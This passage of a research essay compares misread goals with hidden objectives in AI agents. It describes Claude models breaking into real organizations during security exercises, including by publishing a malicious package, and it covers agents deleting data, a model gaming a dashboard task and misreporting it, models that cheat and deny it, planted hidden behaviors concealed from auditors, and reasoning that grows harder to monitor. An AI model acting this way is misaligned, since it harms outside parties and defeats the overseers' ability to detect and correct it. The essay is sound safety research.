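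Their formal rule allows an action only if the user's request, the tool descriptions and the session history support that action and no other. This would stop the agent from deleting the unsaved edits, but it would also stop it from sorting files by date if sorting them by type were equally reasonable. A competent reader also considers how much harm a wrong guess would do, and would treat sorting, which is easy to redo, differently from deleting someone's only copy. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, gives the similar example of "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe. It counts silently choosing any of these as a failure, although archiving would be much easier to undo than permanent deletion.

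People can often agree on such cases. Two members of She's team independently labeled 188 runs of tasks designed to leave out information, and their labels differed on only eight. But agreement may be lower on everyday requests, where the gaps aren't deliberate. The two labelers were also applying a definition they had helped write.

The test's result also depends on how much the imagined reader knows. A reader who had only the words "clean up the project folder" would find the goal badly specified in almost every case. One who knew everything the person valued would almost never need a better instruction, which is close to the view that reading intent requires knowing a person's values. Limiting the reader to information the agent had or could easily get avoids both extremes. People can still disagree about what counts as easy, but checking whether another copy of a file exists usually does.

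### Whether Shah's objection applies

Alignment researchers already make a similar distinction between outer and inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, the training signal, such as a reward, fails to express what people want, while in inner misalignment the signal is right but the system learns to pursue something else. Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, argues that sorting failures into these categories is often confused, which is a reason to be cautious about treating misspecified and misread goals as their runtime versions.

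Shah described two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first, an AI learns to write useful changes to computer code, and human programmers always judge its work correctly during training. Once deployed, it imprisons people and forces them to approve useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. The second scenario adds that the AI knew it was in training and wrote useful code to deceive the programmers while already planning to take over. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment. But the second scenario is just the first with more detail, so if the second is clearly inner misalignment, the first can't be clearly outer misalignment.

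Shah considers several ways to make the categories precise and finds problems with each:

- Comparing the training objective with what people wanted requires knowing how they would have scored situations that never came up in training. In CoinRun, a program computes the reward, so this is fairly clear. With human judges, it depends on which hypothetical judgment one chooses.
- Asking whether the training feedback was good requires deciding whether "good" means rewarding the right outputs or rewarding only those that the system produced for the right reasons.
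- Looking for the main cause often fails because there isn't a single one.

Shah concludes that the terms are more useful for organizing a plan to build aligned AI than for classifying arbitrary failures.

The problem with hypothetical rewards is much less serious for a goal stated at runtime. The competent reader is hypothetical too, but researchers could give the same instruction and folder to several experienced people and see what they do. The agent also received the instruction, whereas a reward that nobody gave could not have affected its training. Learning more about the agent doesn't change whether the instruction was adequate. If the agent turned out to have deleted the edits because of a hidden objective, researchers would diagnose the agent differently, but a competent reader would still have understood the instruction.

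Shah's point about multiple causes does carry over. The request to "handle it" was inadequate, and the agent that paid the tickets also read it badly. It is better to ask separately whether the statement was adequate and whether the behavior followed the most reasonable reading of it, because some failures will have both faults.

*Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay that Shah was responding to, suggests classifying a failure by how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent it. The runtime equivalent would be to ask how much the instruction would have had to change. The answer is useful, but it doesn't show whether the instruction was badly specified or the AI misread it. Adding "don't delete unsaved edits" might have saved the week's work, even though no competent colleague would have needed the reminder.

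### Changing the instruction, the training or the interface

The distinction helps in deciding what to repair. A misspecified goal usually calls for a better instruction. Ji and colleagues recommend naming the exact object to change, which they consider the easiest thing a user can do. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete instructions, found that agents complied less with constraints when these were unclear, and asked few questions. It advises users to state constraints before handing over a task, for example by separating permission to inspect a report from permission to open the records behind it. This advice is based on the test results, but the researchers didn't test whether following it helps.

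A longer instruction can also prevent a particular misreading, but the agent may make the same kind of mistake with the next precaution the user leaves out. Training the agent on tasks where it must respect unstated limits is a more lasting fix.

Sometimes the fault is in the interface rather than in the instruction or the training. The interface is everything between the user and the model, including permissions, confirmation steps and the way the program stores instructions. The study of damaged files counted 56 reports in which the model didn't follow explicit instructions. In some long sessions, the program running the agent had condensed the earlier conversation to save space, and the instruction had dropped out. To the user this looks like a misread goal, but the model no longer had the instruction, so the repair belongs in the interface.

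Changing an agent's interface can help even before anyone knows whether its goal was badly specified or misread. In the PocketOS incident that Ji and colleagues describe, an agent was reportedly working on a company's staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it deleted the live database and its backups. If the agent's credentials had worked only on the staging environment, the live database would have been safe in either case.

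### Simulated exercises on the real internet

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. It later found a fourth. All four involved capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

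The models got into real systems in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded and altered its user records.
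- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, and broke into a neighboring system while looking for it.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and then entered an unrelated organization's machine.

Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access and had arguably been reasonable to believe it. It revised this view in a longer assessment in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It attributed their behavior partly to recklessness and partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on.

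At the start of these exercises, a competent human tester with the same prompt would probably also have treated every reachable system as part of the simulation. The statement about internet access was a claim about the world, but it also limited the goal. If it had been true, the prompt would not have needed to rule out outside systems. The goal was misspecified because the statement was false and the prompt set no other limit.

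That explanation weakens as the Mythos 5 run goes on. The model needed an account to publish the package, and the account required an email address. It looked for a phone number to register the email address, then for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Anthropic had already noted in July that going to such lengths would probably have shown a human participant that this was no longer just an exercise. A competent reader would by then have understood that Anthropic didn't want the model to continue, so continuing counts as a misreading. All four models kept looking for their assigned flag. They were wrong about which systems to leave alone, the same part of the goal that went wrong in the project folder.

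### Separating the false statement from the discounted evidence

In one test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received during the incident and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to be real. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. The model could therefore recognize the evidence. But the copies saw each output without the earlier context, which contained both the false statement and the model's own history, so this comparison can't show which of the two caused the difference. The copies also had to answer a direct question, while the original model was free to ignore the issue.

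In other tests, Anthropic kept the original prompt, paused the record of the run at many points, and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the 250th action, about 15% did, even though evidence of a real connection had accumulated. The false statement alone can't explain that decline, because the prompt was the same throughout.

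Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, with added evidence that the system was real. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that the system might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. Its conduct therefore didn't depend much on whether it thought the target might be real. It abandoned its original route only when a line of output explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

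The researchers then added the missing limit as a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. It never stopped without a reminder. With the reminder, the goal was adequately specified, so the replays in which the model carried on are good evidence of misreading. They also resemble the stock-trading experiments, in which a history of earlier decisions led agents away from a goal they could still identify.

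These replays began partway through an attack, so they don't show what would have happened if the original prompt had stated the scope. Anthropic suggested in July that a clear statement would probably have kept the models off the internet. Its later simulated exercises give some reason to doubt this. They had a stated scope but no solution within it, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was simulated.

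Such behavior can also occur when the connection is intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

The missing limit mattered more for Opus 4.7. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Adding a registration record showing a long-established business made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the company's system in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model read without changing anything. A firmer note in the instructions reduced it to zero, so a better instruction would probably have prevented this incident. Still, a competent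 tester would have asked who had authorized an attack on a real company, and the model raised that question in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

A change to the interface looks promising for the other two models. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a task that had become impossible, the model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command, and the model tried seven more times during the run.

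Mythos 5 most clearly needed different training. Anthropic had left out of its final training some exercises that give the model an impossible task and reward it for accepting that the task can't be done, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy. Anthropic also penalized this version in training for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. It later resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of impossible-task exercises. In simulated tests, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's behavior, though it has not found a single root cause.

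## Whether misread goals are easier to detect than hidden objectives

Anthropic had the prompts from its incidents, so it could replay the incidents with one reminder added and nothing else changed, then count how often the model stopped. Anyone who tests a system with a runtime goal has the same advantage, because the tester picks the goal, can change it, and knows roughly what the system should do with it. If somebody asks for the milk and the robot brings the soup, one run is enough to see that something is wrong.

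A hidden objective is harder to test for because it appears in no input, so the tester has nothing to vary until somebody guesses what the objective might be. The CoinRun agent's training scores did not reveal that it was running to the end wall rather than to the coin. Langosco and colleagues exposed this by moving the coin.

A hidden objective is hard to guess because a wrong objective can fit all the training data. OpenAI's alignment blog gives the example of a medical classifier that learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray instead of looking for signs of disease. It also describes "reward-seeking", a similar error in which a language model pursues whatever it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a reward-seeker behaves as its developers intended. A tester who suspected reward-seeking would still have to find out whether the model values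 approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another objective, such as avoiding modification.

Knowing the goal also helps testers detect some hidden objectives. Suppose a booking agent secretly favors an airline called Northern Air. If a user asks for the cheapest flight and the agent books a more expensive one with Northern, a tester can see that the booking is wrong without having to explain why the agent made it. The agent is much harder to catch if it favors Northern only when two flights cost the same. A known goal therefore helps testers detect both misread goals and hidden objectives wherever the request determines the right behavior.

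### Four tests and what gets past them

The most direct way to use the answer key is a goal swap test. In the example with ten scenes and six objects, a tester can request every object in every scene, and ten attempts at each of the 60 pairs take only 600 runs. That would expose the usual-object rule almost immediately, but the tester would also have to move the objects to expose the old-spot rule. More generally, the tester has to guess which feature of the situation the system might be using in place of the goal, though this is a smaller guess than coming up with an objective from nothing.

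Paraphrase tests catch faults tied to particular words, like those of the robot that could switch on a "stove" but not a "hot plate". They miss systems that ignore the instruction, and they miss misreadings that every wording produces. If a booking agent takes "cheapest", "lowest fare" and "save me money" all to mean the price before baggage fees, its choices will be consistent across wordings but can be wrong for anyone who has to pay for a suitcase.

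A tester can ask the system to restate its goal before it acts, as Herd proposed, and this takes almost no effort. A robot policy that outputs only movements can't answer. A wrong restatement from a language agent is good evidence that it misread the goal, but a correct one is much weaker evidence that it will act on the goal, since some of the stock-trading models recognized their goal and still failed to pursue it.

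A model asked about its goal may also answer falsely. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Cheating is different from misreading a goal, but a model that gives false answers about its conduct may also give them about its goal.

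A probe can read the latent goal without relying on the model to answer honestly. Fitting a probe requires labeled examples, which the tester already has for a runtime goal, having written the goal in each one. Nobody has such labels for a hidden objective unless they planted it. But an accurate reading doesn't show that the goal controls the behavior, since the robot networks encoded the name of the requested object while the arm went elsewhere. A probe can also output only the goals it was fitted to choose among. If those are six groceries, it will output a grocery even if the latent goal really stands for "whatever is in the left corner".

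The table shows three of these tests applied to invented faults in the ten-scene robot. Goal swaps have two columns because moving the objects changes the results so much.

| Fault | Goal swap, usual layout | Goal swap, objects moved | Paraphrase | Probe for the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the scene's usual object | Caught | Caught | Missed | May miss |
| Goes to the requested object's old spot | Missed | Caught | Missed | May miss |
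| Fetches the juice when asked for "the carton of milk" | Missed | Missed | Caught | May catch, if the tester tries that wording |
| Fetches the soup whenever a dog is in the room | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Running the tests together catches more faults than any one of them, but none will catch the fault in the robot that reacts to dogs unless a dog is present during the test. Whether that fault is a misreading or a hidden objective, it is hard to find because the situation that triggers it is rare.

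### How often auditors find hidden objectives

Researchers have planted hidden behaviors in models to measure how well auditors can find them without knowing in advance what they are. In *AuditBench*, the most systematic of these studies, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors. These include a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, a secret goal of making users emotionally attached to the model, and a tendency to grow drastically peppier as a conversation goes on.

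The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on chats that displayed the behavior, and others on documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. Many of the models admitted the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them again not to reveal it. The milder training showed the model examples of answers that didn't reveal the behavior, while the stronger training also penalized answers that did. Fourteen behaviors, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training make 56 models.

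The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With only a chat window, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tools had a second model generate many varied prompts, and the best of these tools raised success to 58%. That tool had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, where the secrecy training was less likely to take effect.

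Success depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that learned their behavior from documents and had the milder secrecy training, but 22.2% for those that learned it from example chats and had the stronger kind. In the harder group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than the chat window alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model that picked up an objective by accident might resemble either group or neither. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group best represents future models.

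Detection also depended on how often the behavior appeared. The investigator reliably found flattery just by chatting, because the model flattered everyone. It rarely found the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a guess to test. It followed up and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs with one version and 14 of 16 with another.

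Tools for examining the network's internal activity sometimes did the same. One, which sorts that activity into labeled features, found features about AI governance in a model that argued against AI regulation. With this help, the investigator found the behavior in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. In other cases the investigator had good evidence and didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The same tool found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A tool meant to push models toward honesty made results worse, because the models often admitted to misconduct they had no tendency toward.

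The test behind these success rates was easy in some respects. The investigator knew there was something to find, had ten guesses, and was given no clean models, so it could not raise a false alarm. Such narrow training may also leave clearer traces than an objective that emerges gradually. But Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available now, and a better investigator might do better with the same tools. Growing peppier is also more of a habit than an objective, so the results are only weak evidence about hidden objectives in the strict sense.

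In an earlier experiment from 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams of human auditors investigate without telling them what was wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three teams found the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but the experiment involved only one model and four teams, and nobody can repeat it with people who have learned the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a study of models that deliberately underperform, in which auditors who could only chat with the models failed to identify them.

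### Guessing the behavior but not the trigger

A newer method removes part of the guesswork. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from a behavior that the tester suspects and write a few hundred blatant examples of it. They then train the model on these examples, but let only a small, random fraction p of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behavior in some situations should pick it up quickly even under this restriction, while a model without it should need more weights or more training. They compare

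R = (behavior score after training the fraction p) / (behavior score after training all the weights).

They tried this on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A large automated search had already found prompts that made this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two. If p is too small, the model learns nothing, and if p is too large, every model learns the behavior and the difference disappears.

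The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were built on. The seven models had learned from example chats and undergone the stronger secrecy training, the combination that had been hardest to audit, but they were smaller than the models in the main AuditBench results. The method's training examples only had to be related to the hidden behavior. For the model that argued against AI regulation, the researchers used answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. However, they had chosen these seven models partly because their behaviors differed clearly from the ordinary model's.

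Five smaller models misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten attempts to elicit the behavior by prompting failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved copies, but the new method succeeded. A tester therefore no longer has to guess when a model misbehaves, but must still guess what it does and be able to retrain it. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger, and Kane and colleagues give no rates for missed behaviors or false alarms, so an auditor can't know how far to trust a clean result.

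### Training a model to answer honestly

Much of this work would be unnecessary if models answered questions about their objectives honestly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about high-school facts. In every exchange, the model gave an answer and then said truthfully whether it was right. Half of the answers were wrong.

They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective in its system prompt and strict instructions not to disclose it. In one task, a user wanted flights for a group of visitors, and the secret objective was to book only American Airlines, although its flights were far more expensive. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures both how many real cases are caught and how well false alarms are avoided. The original GPT-4.1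 always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0, while the retrained model scored 0.98. When asked follow-up questions, the retrained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task. The original revealed none.

It's remarkable that such a small amount of training on school facts carried over to secret plans. But these objectives were hidden only from the user, since the model had them as text in its input. Li and colleagues warn that an objective learned in training may behave differently, and that a model may pursue one without being able to describe it. The study is therefore better evidence about asking a system to restate a goal it was given than about finding a goal fixed in its weights.

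Two further results bear on restatement. The retrained model reported its secret objective whether or not it had managed to carry it out, which it did in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the objective. So it was reporting what it had been told to do, which can differ from what it did. The effect also depended on training the model to admit errors it recognized. When the researchers instead used questions on which GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong, and trained it to make admissions that matched the facts rather than its own view, most of the effect disappeared.

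An honest system can report only its own understanding of the goal. Asking it to restate the goal will reveal a misunderstanding, but not a failure to act on a goal it understands.

The training also reduced how often the model followed the system prompt when it conflicted with a user's message, from 72% of the time to 61%. The researchers traced this drop to the part of the training in which the model learned to give wrong answers.

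### Where the answer key stops helping

In the goal swap tests, a few hundred runs revealed that robots were bringing the wrong groceries, while AuditBench's investigator usually failed on the harder models even though it knew there was something to find. The systems and the faults were very different, though. The robots went for the usual object in most attempts, so their fault was obvious once researchers thought of changing the noun in the instruction.

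A misreading that shows up rarely is much harder to find. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. So 3,000 clean runs are compatible with one misreading per thousand requests, and at that rate an agent that handles 100,000 requests a day would misread about 100 of them. This limit applies only to requests like the tested ones, while the objection to runtime goals is mainly about requests that differ from them.

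The answer key is also incomplete. It shows whether the robot should bring milk or soup, but it doesn't cover everything that "clean up the project folder" permits. When an instruction leaves gaps, a tester has to decide what a competent reader would have done, and may overlook the unsaved edits just as the user did. A misreading can then be as hard to anticipate as a hidden objective.

Even when a rule is explicit, the cause of a failure can be uncertain. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, taken from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the applicable rule and a safe way to follow it, but it then broke the rule and concealed this from the user. The model would have passed a restatement test. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

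### A hidden objective that looks like a misreading

*Why do models task game* examines a related problem, in which models appear to complete a task without doing so. The question is whether they have misunderstood the user, are following a crude habit, or are pursuing a different goal, such as getting a passing grade.

In one experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to make a web dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds. A local script measured the time and checked whether the charts still looked the same, but the automatic test that would have enforced both requirements was switched off. The prompt's instructions were to submit the changes if the model succeeded, and otherwise to undo them and leave the work as a draft.

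In one run, the model wrote early on that it should keep the charts' appearance, and it twice undid changes that spoiled it. Much later it reached 143 milliseconds with output that matched the original only 7.7% of the time. It then wrote that the instructions "don't explicitly say the output must match" and submitted the work without mentioning the change in appearance. The earlier steps show that the model had understood the request well enough, but someone who read only its final reasoning might conclude that it had taken a loosely worded request too literally.

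This happened in 2 of 77 runs. A tester who ran the task 20 times would have about a 59% chance of never seeing it.

The researchers found that such behavior in DeepSeek V4 Pro depended on what the model believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. This suggests that a tester could separate the two faults by keeping the instruction the same and changing only whether anyone will check the result. The change should affect a system with a hidden objective of passing the check, but not one that has simply misread the instruction. The test isn't conclusive, since a system might reasonably take a disabled check as a sign that the requirement no longer matters much. But *Why do models task game* also found that models overrode explicit instructions to undo their work and kept optimizing after being told that no more was needed, which is difficult to explain as an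 attempt to do what the user asked.

A hidden objective could also go undetected in every goal swap. A reward-seeker that recognized a test would follow the tester's instructions carefully, because the tester rewards this. It would correctly answer questions about the goal it was given, and its behavior would match those answers as long as it expected to be graded.

### Less to learn from written reasoning

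In the DeepSeek run, the written reasoning gave the model away, but this kind of evidence is becoming less dependable. *Why do models task game* reports that when models misrepresented their work, their reasoning often contained no plan to deceive. A typical entry was just "Let me summarize what I've done."

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem is growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening in the newest models, some faster than the researchers had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that developers typically have one model review another's actions and reasoning, so less informative reasoning weakens a main safeguard.

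Training can make this worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on the model's visible reasoning. As training went on, the model mentioned its shortcuts less but showed more signs of taking them. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant.

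A system that sincerely misreads its goal has no reason to conceal its interpretation, so this kind of pressure should hide shortcuts and secret objectives more than honest mistakes. That would preserve some of the advantage in detecting misreadings. But a model that writes down less of its reasoning, for any reason, will also write less about how it understood the request, and testers will then have to rely more on its behavior.

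### An experiment with both faults

None of the studies above compares how easily auditors find a misreading and a hidden objective in copies of the same model. Researchers could do this with the booking agent example by training several copies of one language model. One copy would misread "cheapest" as a request for Northern Air, but would correctly book the fastest or most direct flight when asked. Another would aim to send business to Northern whatever the request. Some copies would have neither fault.

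A further set would have both faults, in different parts of the job, to allow a direct comparison within a single model. One copy might misread "refundable" when it books hotels and secretly favor Northern when it books flights. Another would have the faults swapped, in case hotels or flights are easier to audit.

The faults would have to cause errors equally often in ordinary use, because AuditBench's investigator found common behaviors far more easily than rare ones. The researchers would also plant both faults by the same methods and run the experiment with and without secrecy training. Auditors would get equal time and the same tools, and wouldn't know how many faults, if any, a copy had. They would describe any fault they found and say which kind it was, and their reports on the clean copies would show how often they raised false alarms.

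Repeating this at several error rates would show how rare errors can become before the answer key stops being useful. If a fault appears in a fraction p of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 runs when p is 5%, about 600 when it is 0.5%, and about 6,000 when it is 0.05%. If auditors found the misreading much sooner than the hidden objective at all three rates, that would be strong evidence that misread goals are easier to detect. If the gap closed as errors became rarer, detection would depend more on how often a fault occurs than on which kind it is.

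Planting a clean misreading would probably be the hardest part. If Northern always had the cheapest flight in training, a copy might learn to misread one word or to prefer Northern in general, and the examples wouldn't determine which. The researchers would need to include requests that distinguish the two, such as one for the fastest flight when another airline has it. They would then have to check the result with goal swaps on held-out requests before any auditor saw the model.

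## Whether misread goals are easier to correct than hidden objectives

Suppose an auditor finds that the booking agent takes "cheapest" to mean Northern Air. A user can get around this within a minute by asking for "the lowest total fare on any airline". The user could also tell the agent to confirm the flight before paying, or stop it when Northern appears on the screen. None of these remedies changes the agent's weights, and software can apply some of them automatically, as Watts and Cui did with rules for rewriting requests to robots.

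If the agent has a hidden objective of sending business to Northern, an explicit instruction might prevent one bad booking. But the objective stays in the weights, so the next user, who doesn't know about it, isn't protected. Restricting what the agent can buy would limit the damage. Removing the objective takes more training, and then somebody has to show that it worked.

### Showing that a repair worked

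*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for removing knowledge or behavior from trained models, describes the typical failure in safety work as suppressing a skill that someone can still recover. The agent might show no preference for Northern in any test, then favor it again in a situation nobody tested.

A clean test result after retraining is weak evidence that the fault is gone if the test often misses it. On AuditBench's harder models, the investigator found the hidden behavior in 22.2% of runs. Suppose a test has that detection rate and never raises a false alarm, and retraining removes the fault half the time. A clean result then raises the chance that the fault is gone from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.778), or about 56%. A goal swap test that catches a remaining misreading 95% of the time would raise it to about 95%. So even when a misread goal requires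 retraining, its repair should usually be easier to check than the repair of a hidden objective.

Getting a model to admit its objective doesn't remove the objective either. After Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to report its secret objectives, it carried them out about as often as before. Anyone who could edit the system prompt could have deleted those objectives, but editing a prompt can't delete an objective in the weights.

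### What agents find out by asking

A misreading is easiest to fix before the agent acts. Most experiments on correction at this stage give agents incomplete instructions, so strictly speaking they test the repair of misspecified goals, not misread ones. They still show whether agents notice that they might be wrong, as Herd's proposal requires them to.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable results in *SWE-Clar*. They built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before it started coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without questions, 49% with questions, and 75% when it had all the requirements from the start. Asking questions therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap in completion rate between incomplete and full requirements.

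*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks with missing details that became apparent only as they worked. For example, a database query might refer to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Four leading models of early 2026 succeeded on 75–89% of tasks when given full information, but on only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for the missing details.

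Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested newer models on 43 planning problems, such as scheduling drivers. They measured the share of first plans that someone could carry out.

| Experiment | No questions | Agent may ask | All information at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, software jobs, two models | 5–6% | 39–49% | 71–75% |
| Trinh and colleagues, code and database tasks | Near zero | 4–24% | 75–89% |
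| Tang and colleagues, workable first plans | Not tested | 2–42% | 72–95% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the software agents had explicit instructions to clarify the important details, while the agents in the second row had to notice each gap themselves. Trinh and colleagues also count a task as finished only if the agent resolves all of its three to five gaps. An agent that resolved each of four gaps 60% of the time would finish only about 13% of tasks, so the low scores partly reflect this all-or-nothing scoring.

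A model that notices a gap doesn't always ask about it. In 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Similarly, the stock-trading models knew their goal but did not return to it.

### Asking about the right thing

Tang and colleagues measured whether agents ask about facts that matter. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but changes nothing. For each hidden fact h, a solver computes

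Δ_h = min over plans x of max{loss of x without h, loss of x with h}.

This is the loss that even the safest plan risks when the planner doesn't know whether h is true. It is zero if one plan is best either way.

The three models that asked questions regularly learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of similar but irrelevant ones. This small difference disappeared on the large problems. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per large problem but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. GLM-5.3 Flash averaged 0.6 questions per problem overall, and 98% of its first plans were unworkable.

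An agent also needs some sign that there is something to ask about. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, told agents to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. When the search returned one reservation but reported a total of two, the newest Claude and GPT models looked up the second one and never canceled without asking. When the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they canceled in 93–100% of runs.

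Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record exists or two, it must act before asking its first question equally often in both cases, however cautious it is. They could fix the problem by changing the lookup, since the ambiguity was in the database. A misreading in the weights is harder to fix, because every record may look fine to an agent with the wrong idea of "cheapest".

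### What needless questions cost

An agent that asked about everything would catch many misreadings, but few people would want to use it. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine the share of gaps an agent resolves (recall) with the share of its questions that are useful (precision):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps with the only four that are useful, its recall is 80% but its Ask-F1 is about 15%.

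General instructions to be careful tend to make agents hesitate in clear cases too. When Zhao and colleagues told older agents to do only what the user's words authorized, wrongful actions after a count found two records fell from 54% to 9%. But most of these agents also became at least 20 percentage points less likely to act in the clear case, where only one record existed. Training can make agents more selective about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, both vague and clear. Other methods with similar rates of asking led to noticeably worse judgments.

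How much a clarifying question burdens a person depends on how busy they are. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, so a question about one task delays help with the others. But good questions can save work later. In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who received clarifying questions felt less need to double-check the assistant's answers (5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.7) and were slightly more satisfied. Their trust ratings didn't change significantly.

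People who get tired of questions tell the agent to stop asking. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied what happens next. Their agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and a simulated user answered the first request for confirmation with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agents then wrote notes for later sessions, and raters judged 93% of these notes broader than what the user had said. One note, which ended "Just proceed", recorded that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions.

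With these notes loaded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66–81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35–58%. Without them, both rates were below 1%. In one case an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The user's words were imprecise, but a competent assistant would not have applied a remark about a to-do file to company payments. The agent misread the user's attempt to correct its behavior, and this removed the confirmation step that might have caught later mistakes.

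### The regress of corrections

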